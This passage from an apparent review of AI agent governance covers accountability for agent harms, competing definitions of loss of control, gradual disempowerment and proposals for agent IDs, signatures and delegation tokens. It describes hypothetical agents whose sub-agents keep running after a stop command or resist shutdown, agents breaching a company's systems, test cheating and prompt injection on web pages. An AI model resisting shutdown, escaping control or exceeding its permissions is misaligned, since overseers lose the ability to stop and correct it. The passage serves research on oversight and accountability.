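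They propose that society agree on a baseline of good practice for each role. After an accident, investigators would ask who had departed from it. If the baseline required reversible deletion, the harness company would answer to the son, and if it also required operators to keep backups, the accounting firm would too. The division of responsibility could vary by setting. For a diagnostic agent, more might fall on the doctor who uses it in a hospital, but on the developer if it is marketed directly to consumers.

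The principle requires somebody to answer for a harm but doesn't specify who. It also leaves a gap when everyone followed the baseline and the agent still caused harm, since investigators would find no departure from good practice. Strict liability would close that gap, but the paper makes no firm recommendation about how to structure accountability, and it leaves open how companies that share a role should divide their duties. OpenAI has an interest in how both questions are settled because it is a developer and deployer. The principle also covers only "direct" harms, so a bias like the hiring agent's, visible only across a thousand companies, may include no single harm that anyone could bring under it.

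### Claims that accountability is unachievable

Nguyen and colleagues based their case for constitutive unaccountability on published papers and interviews. They searched a research database for papers on AI or algorithms that used "unaccountable" or a related word, followed citations, and selected 15 papers. They then reanalysed an earlier project's 27 interviews with 13 technical, seven legal and seven sociotechnical experts.

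They identified 20 conditions in this material and grouped them into nine categories. They turned each condition into a diagnostic question, such as whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, they detected 17 of the 20 conditions.

They also looked for passages that described one condition as producing or strengthening another, and kept eight links between categories, each supported by at least three passages. One link is that dividing work among companies makes a system harder to understand, because each company has its own secrets and gaps in its documents. Another is that this division makes it easier to shift blame. Commercial secrecy also makes a system harder to understand, which in turn makes it harder to oversee one that acts quickly or keeps changing. In the accounting case, the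 harness company might not know that the model company had updated the model the previous week, and each could plausibly blame the other.

If agents create sub-agents that create more sub-agents, the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it. An AI engineer said that an error in a probabilistic system can't be traced to one line of one file, as it might be in ordinary software. The interviews contained 20 passages about professionals who did not know of, or did not use, the standards meant for them, a theme absent from the 15 papers. These counts measure how much material the researchers found, not how common a problem is.

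The condition most likely to be permanent is that nobody can punish software, but that only means software is the wrong party to hold accountable. A computer science professor among the interviewees compared an AI to a dog that bites: "You are going to sue the person who owns the dog."

Nguyen and colleagues ask when accountability is impossible "regardless of effort", and they place the conditions on a continuum. At one end, an organisation can solve the problem with existing measures, such as allocating responsibilities clearly. In the middle, a solution needs new rules or incentives, which powerful companies may resist. Accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, and even there a legislature can make people liable regardless of fault. "Regardless of effort" is therefore true only if effort excludes changing the arrangement, and even then it is false for the easiest conditions.

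The evidence could not have supported a stronger conclusion, because the search favoured authors who already thought of AI as unaccountable, and experts can report obstacles without being able to establish that no one could remove them. The argument does show a drawback of strict liability, however. A law could make the harness company pay the son even if nobody could explain why the model confused him with his father, so in Bovens's terms he would get the consequences without a full explanation.

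Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask whether software could supply part of that explanation. They argue that accountability exists to improve conduct as well as to punish, and set out a research agenda for agents that can give accounts, demand them from others and change their behaviour as a result. Such an agent might explain how it matched the records and adopt a safer procedure, but it could not repay $8,000, so a person or company would also have to answer.

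### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga approach the question mathematically. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares among the people and AI agents involved, and set four requirements:

- *Attributability*: a party can have a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability*: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that party did and knew.
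- *Non-vacuity*: at least one party's share must reach some minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. Suppose the accounting firm uses one agent to propose deletions and another to check them. The employee corrects some of the results, and the first agent adapts to the corrections. Each AI agent has an autonomy score, which is the product of two fractions. These are roughly the share of its behaviour that its supervisor would not approve and the share of its information that the supervisor cannot infer. If the fractions are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72.

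Let Λ be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no party in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If there are *n* parties, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). That total is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold, called the *Accountability Horizon*, is about 0.67 for three parties. With a score (Λ) of 0.72, each party can take at most 28% of the responsibility, or 84% in total, which leaves 16% with nobody. Audits and oversight boards cannot close this gap, though greater transparency can, but only by making the agents more predictable, which lowers Λ.

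The result also depends on three technical assumptions. The first is that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and a part that is its own. The second is that a party has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it has some effect on that outcome. The third is that the feedback settles into a single stable pattern.

Loops between people and agents are common, so that condition is realistic. The other conditions are harder to accept. The proof requires a stable pattern of feedback, and a single irreversible deletion is not one. It also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, but the harness company affected the son's loss by allowing permanent deletion. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that an outsider's action leaves the loop's equations unchanged, but the action could still affect the outcome because it may be an input to those equations.

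The foreseeability requirement causes the most trouble. If a driver runs a red light knowing that there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the requirement limits the driver's share to 5%. If nobody else contributed, the other 95% is left unassigned, although no AI was involved. Courts instead ask whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm, and a small chance can be enough for full liability. The paper avoids the problem below its threshold only by assuming that the parties' abilities to foresee an outcome add up to at least 1.

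There is also no evidence yet that real systems cross the threshold. The paper's three main examples, from medicine, finance and government, are all on the governable side, and the financial one crosses the threshold only when the authors raise its agents' autonomy. The paper's 3,000 simulated systems test only whether the mathematics is consistent, so they don't establish that it describes actual deployments. Shares of responsibility can also go to AI agents. In the three-party loop, two of the three shares belong to software that cannot pay, so even a complete division might leave the son with little.

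Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible together. They mention *joint and several liability*, an existing legal rule of this kind, which lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. If a court found the accounting firm and both technology companies liable in this way, the son could collect all $8,000 from the firm. The firm could then try to recover part of it from the technology companies, unless its contracts prevented this. It would have to show what each company had contributed to the harm, but Cheong and colleagues observe that few of the parties who shape an agent's behaviour leave traceable evidence of their part in it.

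## What accountability scholars and catastrophic-risk writers mean by loss of control

At the accounting firm, the employee could have rejected the list of deletions, and the firm could have switched the agent off. Whether the firm was still losing control of its records depends on what "loss of control" means. In accountability research, people lose control when they hand decisions to software and can no longer understand, contest or stop what it does, even if it works as its designers intended. Writers on catastrophic risk mostly use the phrase for AI systems that nobody can restrain. A government that confuses the two meanings may adopt a remedy for one problem and assume it also addresses the other.

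### Control that people give up

Accountability scholars seldom define loss of control in a single sentence. The closest to a definition is Chan and colleagues' account of collective disempowerment, in which a community delegates decisions until it can neither understand them nor easily take them back. This kind of loss comes in degrees and can leave someone else firmly in control, such as a company whose agents run a city's services.

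Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply a similar idea to the individual user. The authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. They argue that risks to people rise with the control a user cedes, and they divide agents into five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
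| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The person |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | The person decides how each function works, the system when to use it |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | The person decides what the functions do, the system how to carry them out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | The person decides which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
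| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

The agent that booked the trip to Lisbon would be a multi-step agent, because programmers wrote its tools but the model chose which to use and when to stop.

Mitchell and colleagues assessed the levels by collecting statements about agents from research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, and reasoned about how each would change as users gave up more control. A benefit often came with a risk. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can shop for its owner, but it can also empty the account. Risks to privacy, safety and security grew with autonomy, and the authors saw no clear benefit in full autonomy.

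The paper explains how harm could arise but does not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy. It also accepts that some benefits, including assistance and relevance, can grow with autonomy, so its conclusion assumes that a multi-step agent can deliver nearly all of them. Its main historical example is weak support because the system involved only reported a threat, which puts it near the bottom of the paper's own scale. In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews prepared for war until people checked other warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep a human check before an irreversible act.

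The top level is also ambiguous. The text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", while the list of levels mentions only new code. Many programming agents write and run new code inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes can do little damage, and a programmer reviews the results. These agents are fully autonomous under the list's definition but not the text's. The text's narrower definition is easier to defend, because under the wider one, objections to full autonomy would also apply to tools that people already supervise.

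Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate two things that this scale combines. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make independently of what an agent is capable of. They define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it work without its user's involvement, and their five levels describe the user's role:

1. *Operator*: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. This is narrower than the usual sense of an operator as whoever sets the agent running.
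2. *Collaborator*: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. *Consultant*: the agent plans and acts, and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over.
4. *Approver*: the agent does the work, and the user's part is to give or refuse approval.
5. *Observer*: the user watches.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and task stay the same. It can browse the web and run code, and the user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the first level, the user decides what to read and the agent suggests search terms. At the third, the agent draws up a research plan and asks the user to check its sources. The agent would arguably be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' list at every level, because it can always write and run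 code.

The example shows that people can have a highly capable agent without accepting a highly autonomous one. It does not refute the claim that ceding control adds risk, which Feng and colleagues largely share. A role also does not protect users who cannot perform it. The accounting firm's employee was supposed to approve the agent's actions, but with 400 deletions on the list, approval meant little more than clicking a button. More capable agents can produce longer and more specialised work, so users may have less control even if the design stays the same.

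Both scales cover only the agent and its user, so they leave out people like the son, who never used the agent and had no control to give up.

### Systems outside anyone's control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes loss of control as AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The wording in the 2025 edition was "no clear path to regaining control". The new definition also covers cases where people know how to regain control but doing so would cause serious harm, for example if the only way to stop a system were to shut down data centres that hospitals also relied on.

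The word "anyone" makes this definition narrow. It excludes a stolen system that criminals are directing and the AI agents of a company that has gained power over a city, because someone still controls the AI in both cases.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a loss. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and it must run where it has the access and opportunity to do so. The usual worry is *misalignment*, in which a system's goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. But a system without aims of its own could also undermine control if a person instructed it to.

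The European Union's code of practice, which AI companies can voluntarily use to comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control more broadly. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing one of these abilities is enough, and the loss need not last.

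Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, point out that a literal reading of the code's definition of loss of control would cover a model that cheats on a test, since its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task. They doubt that the drafters meant this. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

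*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a United Nations press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gave another definition in September 2026, after agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached Hugging Face's systems. Under this definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can no longer reliably "direct, constrain or stop" it. That could include a system that people later stop at little cost, which Bengio and colleagues' definition would exclude.

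The evidence also changed quickly. In February 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. By September, the UN panel's co-chair said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Bengio chaired the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and was one of the code's chairs, so the differences in wording do not come from rival schools of thought.

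Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what kinds of event writers have in mind. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They proposed three categories, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt:

- A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to contain. They do not count it as loss of control.
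- *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios were of this kind.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios were of this kind.

They set the boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from American emergency planning. But they used the same dollar estimate to measure both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a loss that is small but lasting. They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, and dropped every scenario whose cost they could not estimate. These choices are part of the reason the 12 include no small or gradual losses.

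### Gradual disempowerment

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, their main subject, from *passive* loss, in which reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions undermines human control. Passive loss is close to the accountability sense of the term. Their chapter on human autonomy describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. This tendency could contribute to passive loss, but the experiment did not test whether any institution had lost control.

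In a 2025 paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued that passive loss could itself become a catastrophe. One of them, David Krueger, had also co-written the 2023 paper on agentic systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
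2. If AI does more of this work, companies and states will depend on people less. A strike or a refusal to obey orders will then carry less weight.
3. Losses in one area will speed up losses in others. For example, companies that need few workers could use their profits to lobby a government that no longer relies on taxing wages.
4. People could end up permanently unable to influence the institutions that govern them, even though no AI system had tried to seize power.

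Chan and colleagues had described gradual delegation in similar terms, but they did not argue that it would become permanent. The claim of permanence is the hardest to support. States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent because they depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them are unresponsive to their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so strong institutions may preserve people's influence if they exist before states come to depend less on their citizens.

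Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, place both kinds of loss of control on one spectrum, from an AI system rapidly copying itself out of its developer's reach to people gradually losing power. A single spectrum is useful for planning, but it could suggest that gradual loss is a milder or earlier form of rapid loss, when either can occur without the other.

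The definitions give or imply these answers:

| | Who loses control | Over what | Can they regain it? | Must the system have its own aims? | What would show the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A community | Its collective decisions | Yes, but with growing difficulty | No | People cannot explain or take back the decisions they delegated |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Mainly the user | An agent's actions | Yes, while people can override it | No | The agent acts outside the limits people set |
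| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity | The economy, the state and culture | Perhaps not | No | Institutions need people less and respond to them less |
| Bengio and colleagues (safety report) | Everyone | One or more AI systems | Only at extreme cost, if at all | No, though it is the usual worry | Serious attempts to restore control fail or prove ruinous |
| Samwald and colleagues (EU code) | Humans, without saying which | A model | Unspecified | No | People cannot reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
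| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans, without saying which | An autonomous AI system | Unspecified | No, though conflicting goals are one route | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system |

### A benefits office that cannot overrule its agent

Suppose a benefits office buys an agent to decide 12,000 housing claims a month, and the agent does that job. A proper review takes an hour and a caseworker has 150 hours a month, so checking every decision would take 80 caseworkers. The office has kept four, who can check 600 claims, or 5%. Its payment software accepts decisions only from the agent. When a caseworker finds that the agent has wrongly refused a claim, she can ask it to reconsider, but if it refuses again, she cannot pay the claimant.

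The office has lost control of its decisions in the accountability sense. A court could question its director, but the director could not explain the refusals. The claimants are even worse off, because nobody who hears their complaints has the power to resolve them.

Under the safety report's definition, nobody has lost control, because the director can switch the agent off and the supplier can change it. Switching it off would leave 12,000 households a month waiting for a decision, which is a serious consequence but does not put the agent beyond everyone's control. The EU code is harder to apply. The office cannot reliably direct the agent, but the supplier may be able to, and a single office would hardly affect the EU market, though hundreds of offices with the same agent might.

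The accountability sense of loss of control covers the office's dependence but does not include the important distinction between an agent that would stop at once and one that would resist being stopped.

To regain control, the office needs a way to pay claimants without the agent's approval, caseworkers with the authority to overrule it, and reasons that claimants can challenge. Appeals would direct the caseworkers' time to disputed decisions. If 4% of claimants appealed, the four caseworkers could review all 480 cases. Legislators could also require humans to make some kinds of decision. An off switch would help little, since the office already has one and cannot use it without disrupting payments. Testing the agent for hidden goals might find nothing wrong.

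### An agent that keeps running

In the other case, the owner of an online shop uses an agent to order stock. On Friday evening she presses "stop", and her screen shows the agent as stopped. But a sub-agent on a rented server keeps placing orders until Monday, when the hosting company closes the account. The unwanted stock costs her $6,000.

The UN panel's wording seems to cover what happened that weekend, because the owner could not reliably stop the agent. The EU code's wording fits less well, because it refers to a model and the fault may lie in the harness. The company serving the model could also have cut off access at any time. The safety report's definition excludes the incident because the hosting company regained control easily. Stix and colleagues would call the incident a deviation.

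The $6,000 loss is a poor guide to how worrying this incident is. If the stop command failed to reach the sub-agent, a programmer can fix the fault, but if the agent acted to prevent its own shutdown, the incident would be a warning about what more capable agents might do. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations could be such warnings. The Singapore Consensus, a safety research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), also treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning. Investigators concerned only with who should pay for the stock might never ask which explanation was true.

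The shop needs a stop command that reaches every sub-agent and works without the agent's cooperation. A spending limit would reduce the damage if the command failed, but a right of appeal would not have stopped any of the orders. The Singapore Consensus includes interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents. If the agent had resisted shutdown, its developer would also need to test for that behaviour before release.

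Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, which would help in both cases. If the benefits agent could only recommend refusals, the office would still control payments.

Other remedies can work against each other. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and the Singapore Consensus warns that people may then struggle to understand the oversight. A second agent watching the shop's orders might have stopped them on Friday night, but only if it could tell that they came from the owner's agent. In the benefits office, a second agent checking the first could become another system that the caseworkers cannot overrule.

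## Proposals for agent identifiers

While the sub-agent kept ordering stock over the weekend, the shop's suppliers would have received ordinary-looking orders from a regular customer. They could not have known that software had placed the orders, or that its owner had tried to stop it. An *agent identifier* is a mark on an agent's outputs that shows an agent is involved and, in stronger forms, which one. Shavit and colleagues discussed the idea briefly in 2023, and Chan and colleagues developed it the next year in *Visibility into AI Agents*.

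### Three design choices

Anyone designing an identifier has to settle three questions:

- *Which outputs carry it?* An image could carry a watermark, which is a hidden pattern, while a request to a website could carry an extra line in its header, the part of a message that describes the rest. A designer could mark every output or only significant ones, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power.
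- *Who can see it?* When an agent makes a payment, the identifier could be visible to the bank, to the person receiving the money or to both. Other agents may also need to see it, because harm can come from several agents interacting.
- *How specific is it?* It might show only that some agent was involved, which would satisfy a law requiring bots to disclose that they are not human. An investigator would need one that points to a particular agent.

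A specific identifier can link to an *agent card*, a record with three parts. The first describes the underlying system, including test results and past incidents. The second describes the particular agent: its tools, permissions and lifetime, and whether a person or another agent started it. The third lists the people and companies involved. The card could also record the goal the user set and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing, though the agent's apparent goal would be much harder to fill in.

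If people reported an agent for running financial scams, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. A longer card would be more useful but would also reveal more and take more work to compile, so Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of detail should rise with the risk.

### Identifying an instance

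*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares a specific identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one aeroplane but can be used to look up its maintenance history and information about every aeroplane of the same model. The proposed ID likewise combines an *identifier*, which is a unique string of characters, with *attributes*, which are any information attached or linked to it.

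The identifier refers to an *instance*, such as a single chat session, which corresponds to one user and one history of interaction. Two instances of the same system can behave very differently if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks one of the sessions. A service that could identify only the system would have to block both users or neither.

People can copy and combine software in ways that they cannot copy and combine aeroplanes, so the paper suggests rules for awkward cases:

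- If a user asks for a second answer to the same message and continues both conversations, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the original.
- If a user reopens a saved session, it keeps its old ID, because earlier incidents may still be relevant.
- If software combines two instances into a new one, the new one gets an ID with links to both, since they may go on running separately.
- If an instance starts sub-agents, each sub-agent's ID links to its *ancestor*, and the ancestor's ID links to its *descendants*.

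The last rule would make sub-agents easier to trace, but only where the deployer can detect the new instance. A user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one, which leaves no link between the two. To catch this, the deployer would have to compare the user's sessions for similarities, which the paper suggests may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings because it is invasive. As a start, the paper suggests that deployers attach only a description of the system, a database of its incidents, and the ancestor and descendant links.

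### Why existing marks are not enough

Websites already have several ways of telling visitors apart. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to use a service. It usually identifies a customer or a device, and only to that service. If the traveller's agent from the Lisbon example misbehaved at both an airline and a hotel site, the two companies would see different keys and could not tell that one agent was responsible. User accounts distinguish customers from each other but not from their own agents. IP addresses, the numbers that computers use to reach each other online, can change, and several people can share one.

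Watermarks can show that AI produced a picture or text, but they do not normally contain information about the AI instance that produced it, and they cannot mark actions such as booking a hotel. CAPTCHAs, which ask visitors to prove they are human, are designed to detect machines but not to identify them, and software has become better at passing them.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper funded by Microsoft, traces these problems to the internet's reliance on accounts. An agent may log in once and take thousands of actions, sometimes for several people. Investigators therefore need to know which agent acted, under what authority and in which chain of delegation, as well as who logged in.

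How much an ID would add depends on the case. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical criminal whose agent starts sub-agents at several deployers to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But the paper concedes that the police could probably do the same by tracing IP addresses, so IDs might only save time. Its example of a malfunctioning agent makes a stronger case for IDs. A service can revoke the agent's API key, but the agent can move on to other services. If several services report the same ID to the deployer, the deployer can recognise that one agent is causing the problems and shut it down.

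### When a service can trust an ID

Four conditions must hold before a service can rely on an ID, and failure of any of the first three corresponds to a kind of attack:

1. *The ID that arrives is the one its author created.* In *tampering*, an attacker alters the ID on the way, for example by deleting a past incident.
2. *The claimed author really created it.* In *ID spoofing*, an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a reputable deployer. A digital signature from the real deployer would expose the fake.
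3. *The ID belongs to the instance presenting it.* In *instance spoofing*, an attacker attaches somebody else's genuine ID to his own agent. Deployers could make this harder by cryptographically binding an ID to each output.
4. *The service trusts the author.* Cryptography cannot establish this.

Instance spoofing is especially dangerous for ordinary users. If a thief's agent sends spam under a stolen ID, the records will point to an innocent person, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and that everyone who can read an ID be told if it is compromised. Both precautions are sensible, but the second works only after somebody has noticed the theft. Owners can also lend their IDs, though Chan and colleagues expect some to hesitate because a borrower could damage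 the ID's reputation. They think it is harder to stop people from passing on what they obtained with an ID, as when an adult buys alcohol for a minor.

The fourth condition has gone unmet before. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe how the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Even an honest author can supply outdated information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

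### Signing a request

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The deployer keeps a private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *RFC 9421*, an internet standard from 2024, specify how to sign a message in HTTP, the format in which programs exchange requests with websites. If an agent were buying an airline ticket, the process could work like this:

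1. The deployer's software chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the web address, the agent's ID and a digest of the order. A digest is a short code computed from the order, which changes if the order does.
2. It adds the name of the key, the time of signing, an expiry time and a *nonce*, a number that it will use only once.
3. It arranges all of this in a standard form, computes the signature with the private key, and sends the request with the signature and a list of the parts covered.
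4. The airline rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed the content of a covered part, the check fails.

The standard form is necessary because computers along the route may legitimately rearrange parts of a message. Those computers are also a reason to sign requests. *IDs for AI Systems* relies on TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, to prevent tampering. But a request may travel over several TLS connections, and TLS protects it only within each one.

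The standard does not specify how the airline finds the right public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft by authors at Cloudflare and Google, applies the method to bots and other automated programs. In an earlier message to a standards mailing list, Meunier (2025) described how the sender would publish its keys at a standard address and include a line in each request to help the recipient find them.

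A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the covered parts and that nobody has changed them since. If a deployer uses one key for all its agents, the signature proves which instance sent the request only if it also covers the instance's ID. An attacker along the route could change anything the signature does not cover without invalidating it. For example, if the deployer signed the web address but not the order, the attacker could change the flight from 5 March to 3 May. An attacker could also copy a signed request and send it again, which the nonce and expiry time help prevent. If the agent itself chose 3 May by mistake, a signature covering the order would still be valid.

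### Delegated authority

The airline also can't tell from a signature whether the traveller allowed the purchase. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that would let a service verify that its visitor is an AI agent acting for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action.

They build on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account at another service. A calendar program, for example, can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. They also use OpenID Connect, an extension through which a trusted provider vouches for a person's identity. Their design has three digital documents, or *tokens*:

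- The *user's ID token* identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
- The *delegation token*, which the person signs, connects the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires or how to check whether the person has withdrawn it.

Without such a credential, the traveller could give the agent her card number and tell it to spend no more than $600. A mistake, or an instruction an attacker hid on a web page, might still lead it to spend more. With the credential, a booking service could store the card securely and refuse any charge above $600, so the limit would hold even if somebody deceived the agent.

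Many instructions are less precise. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate a plain request into exact rules about which files, accounts and services the agent may use, and that the person could correct and approve these rules before work begins. Reviewing rules in advance uses people's attention better than constant requests for permission, which people learn to grant without reading, as the accounting firm's employee did. But exact rules are better at limiting what an agent can access than at defining what it means to do the task well; a $600 limit, for example, would not stop the agent from booking the wrong day.

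### A flight and two sub-agents

Suppose the traveller's agent runs on the servers of a company called TripCo. It starts one sub-agent at TripCo to compare fares, and another at a different company, StayBot, to ask hotels about late arrival. The main agent then buys the ticket. If the companies combined these proposals, the three IDs might look like this:

| Field | Main agent | Fare sub-agent | Hotel sub-agent | Who may read it |
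|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | tripco:4821 | tripco:4822 | staybot:0917 | Every service the instance contacts |
| Ancestor | None | tripco:4821 | tripco:4821 | Every service the instance contacts |
| Purpose | Buy a flight to Lisbon | Compare fares | Ask about late arrival | The service concerned |
| Limits | One ticket, up to $600 | No purchases | No payments | The service concerned |
| Expires | In 24 hours | In one hour | In 24 hours | The service concerned |
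| System description and incidents | Link | Link | Link | Anyone with the ID |
| Traveller's identity | Included | Withheld | Withheld | The airline, and investigators with legal authority |

When the main agent buys the ticket, the airline checks the signature, confirms that the traveller authorised a purchase of up to $600, and charges her card. If the hotel sub-agent malfunctions and sends one hotel 300 messages, the hotel can report the ID to StayBot, which can stop the sub-agent and use the ancestor link to alert TripCo. Without the link, StayBot might not know that TripCo was involved.

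The weak point is the handover between the two companies. OAuth assumes that a person consents directly and passes authority only once, to one program. *AI Identity* (2026) reviewed the relevant standards and found none ready for production that would let every service along a longer chain trace authority back to the person who started it. If developers use OAuth unchanged, an agent may present the traveller's own token, and services then cannot tell the agent from the traveller.

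*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, includes an optional field for the complete chain of delegation. The only required delegation field identifies whoever delegated authority most recently. For the hotel sub-agent, that would be the main agent, so StayBot could follow the specification and still leave the hotel unable to find out that a particular traveller was behind the messages.

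However, the hotel does not need her name to answer a question about late arrival. With *selective disclosure*, an agent reveals only the part of a credential that a service needs, such as the fact that a real person is responsible. South and colleagues describe a format for this, called verifiable credentials, which can also avoid dependence on one login provider that could record every service the agent visits. But developers would have to rebuild functions that existing login systems provide, such as cancelling a credential. South and colleagues expect a mixture of verifiable credentials and existing login systems to be most practical.

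Even if an agent discloses only selected information about its user, websites that see the same identifier can combine their records to learn the user's habits, as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that attackers could use leaked records to find valuable targets, then plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit most. Using a new identifier for each task would make tracking harder, but it would also make it harder for services to learn about an agent's earlier incidents. Governments could also force a deployer to reveal who is behind an identifier. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues argue that anyone given access to such records should see only the minimum they need, such as aggregate figures or records without names. Someone investigating a particular user could get identifiable records by showing a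 compelling need, getting a third party's approval, or both.

### IDs as shared infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* places IDs within a larger set of systems outside the agents. It compares building such systems, as opposed to changing the agents, to installing traffic lights as opposed to training drivers. The infrastructure has three functions: attributing actions and information to agents and people, shaping how agents interact with others, and responding when something goes wrong, for instance by undoing an agent's action.

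IDs belong to the first function, together with *certification*, which provides evidence for claims about an agent, and *identity binding*, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognized person or company. Delegation credentials are one way to bind an identity, and signatures help to show that an ID is genuine. Identity binding does not require publishing anyone's name. A trusted intermediary could hold an operator's identity until somebody had a legal claim, much as a car's number plate can be traced to its registered owner without displaying the owner's name. Identity binding would make it easier to apply Shavit and colleagues' principle that at least one human entity should answer for an agent's harms, because an injured person would know where to begin a claim.

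An agent ID is useless until other organisations recognise it, whereas a company that builds a way to undo its agents' mistakes benefits even if no other company does so. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this point in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They write that once agents deal with agents from other organisations, many safeguards depend on shared rules and public infrastructure that no single deployer can supply. They count agent identity standards among the gaps.

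### Who would require IDs

Criminals have good reason to avoid IDs, and honest operators have little reason to be the first to use them. The proposals therefore rely mainly on service providers to create demand. A bank, for example, could refuse agents without IDs or serve them more slowly. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends slower service while experiments with IDs remain limited.

An agent could get around such a rule by posing as a person and using the bank's ordinary website instead of an API. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that agents were bad at this, but by 2025 OpenAI's Operator could compare products and buy goods in a web browser. Tang and Saadé add that agents can behave as websites expect human visitors to, so software that looks for unusual behaviour may miss them.

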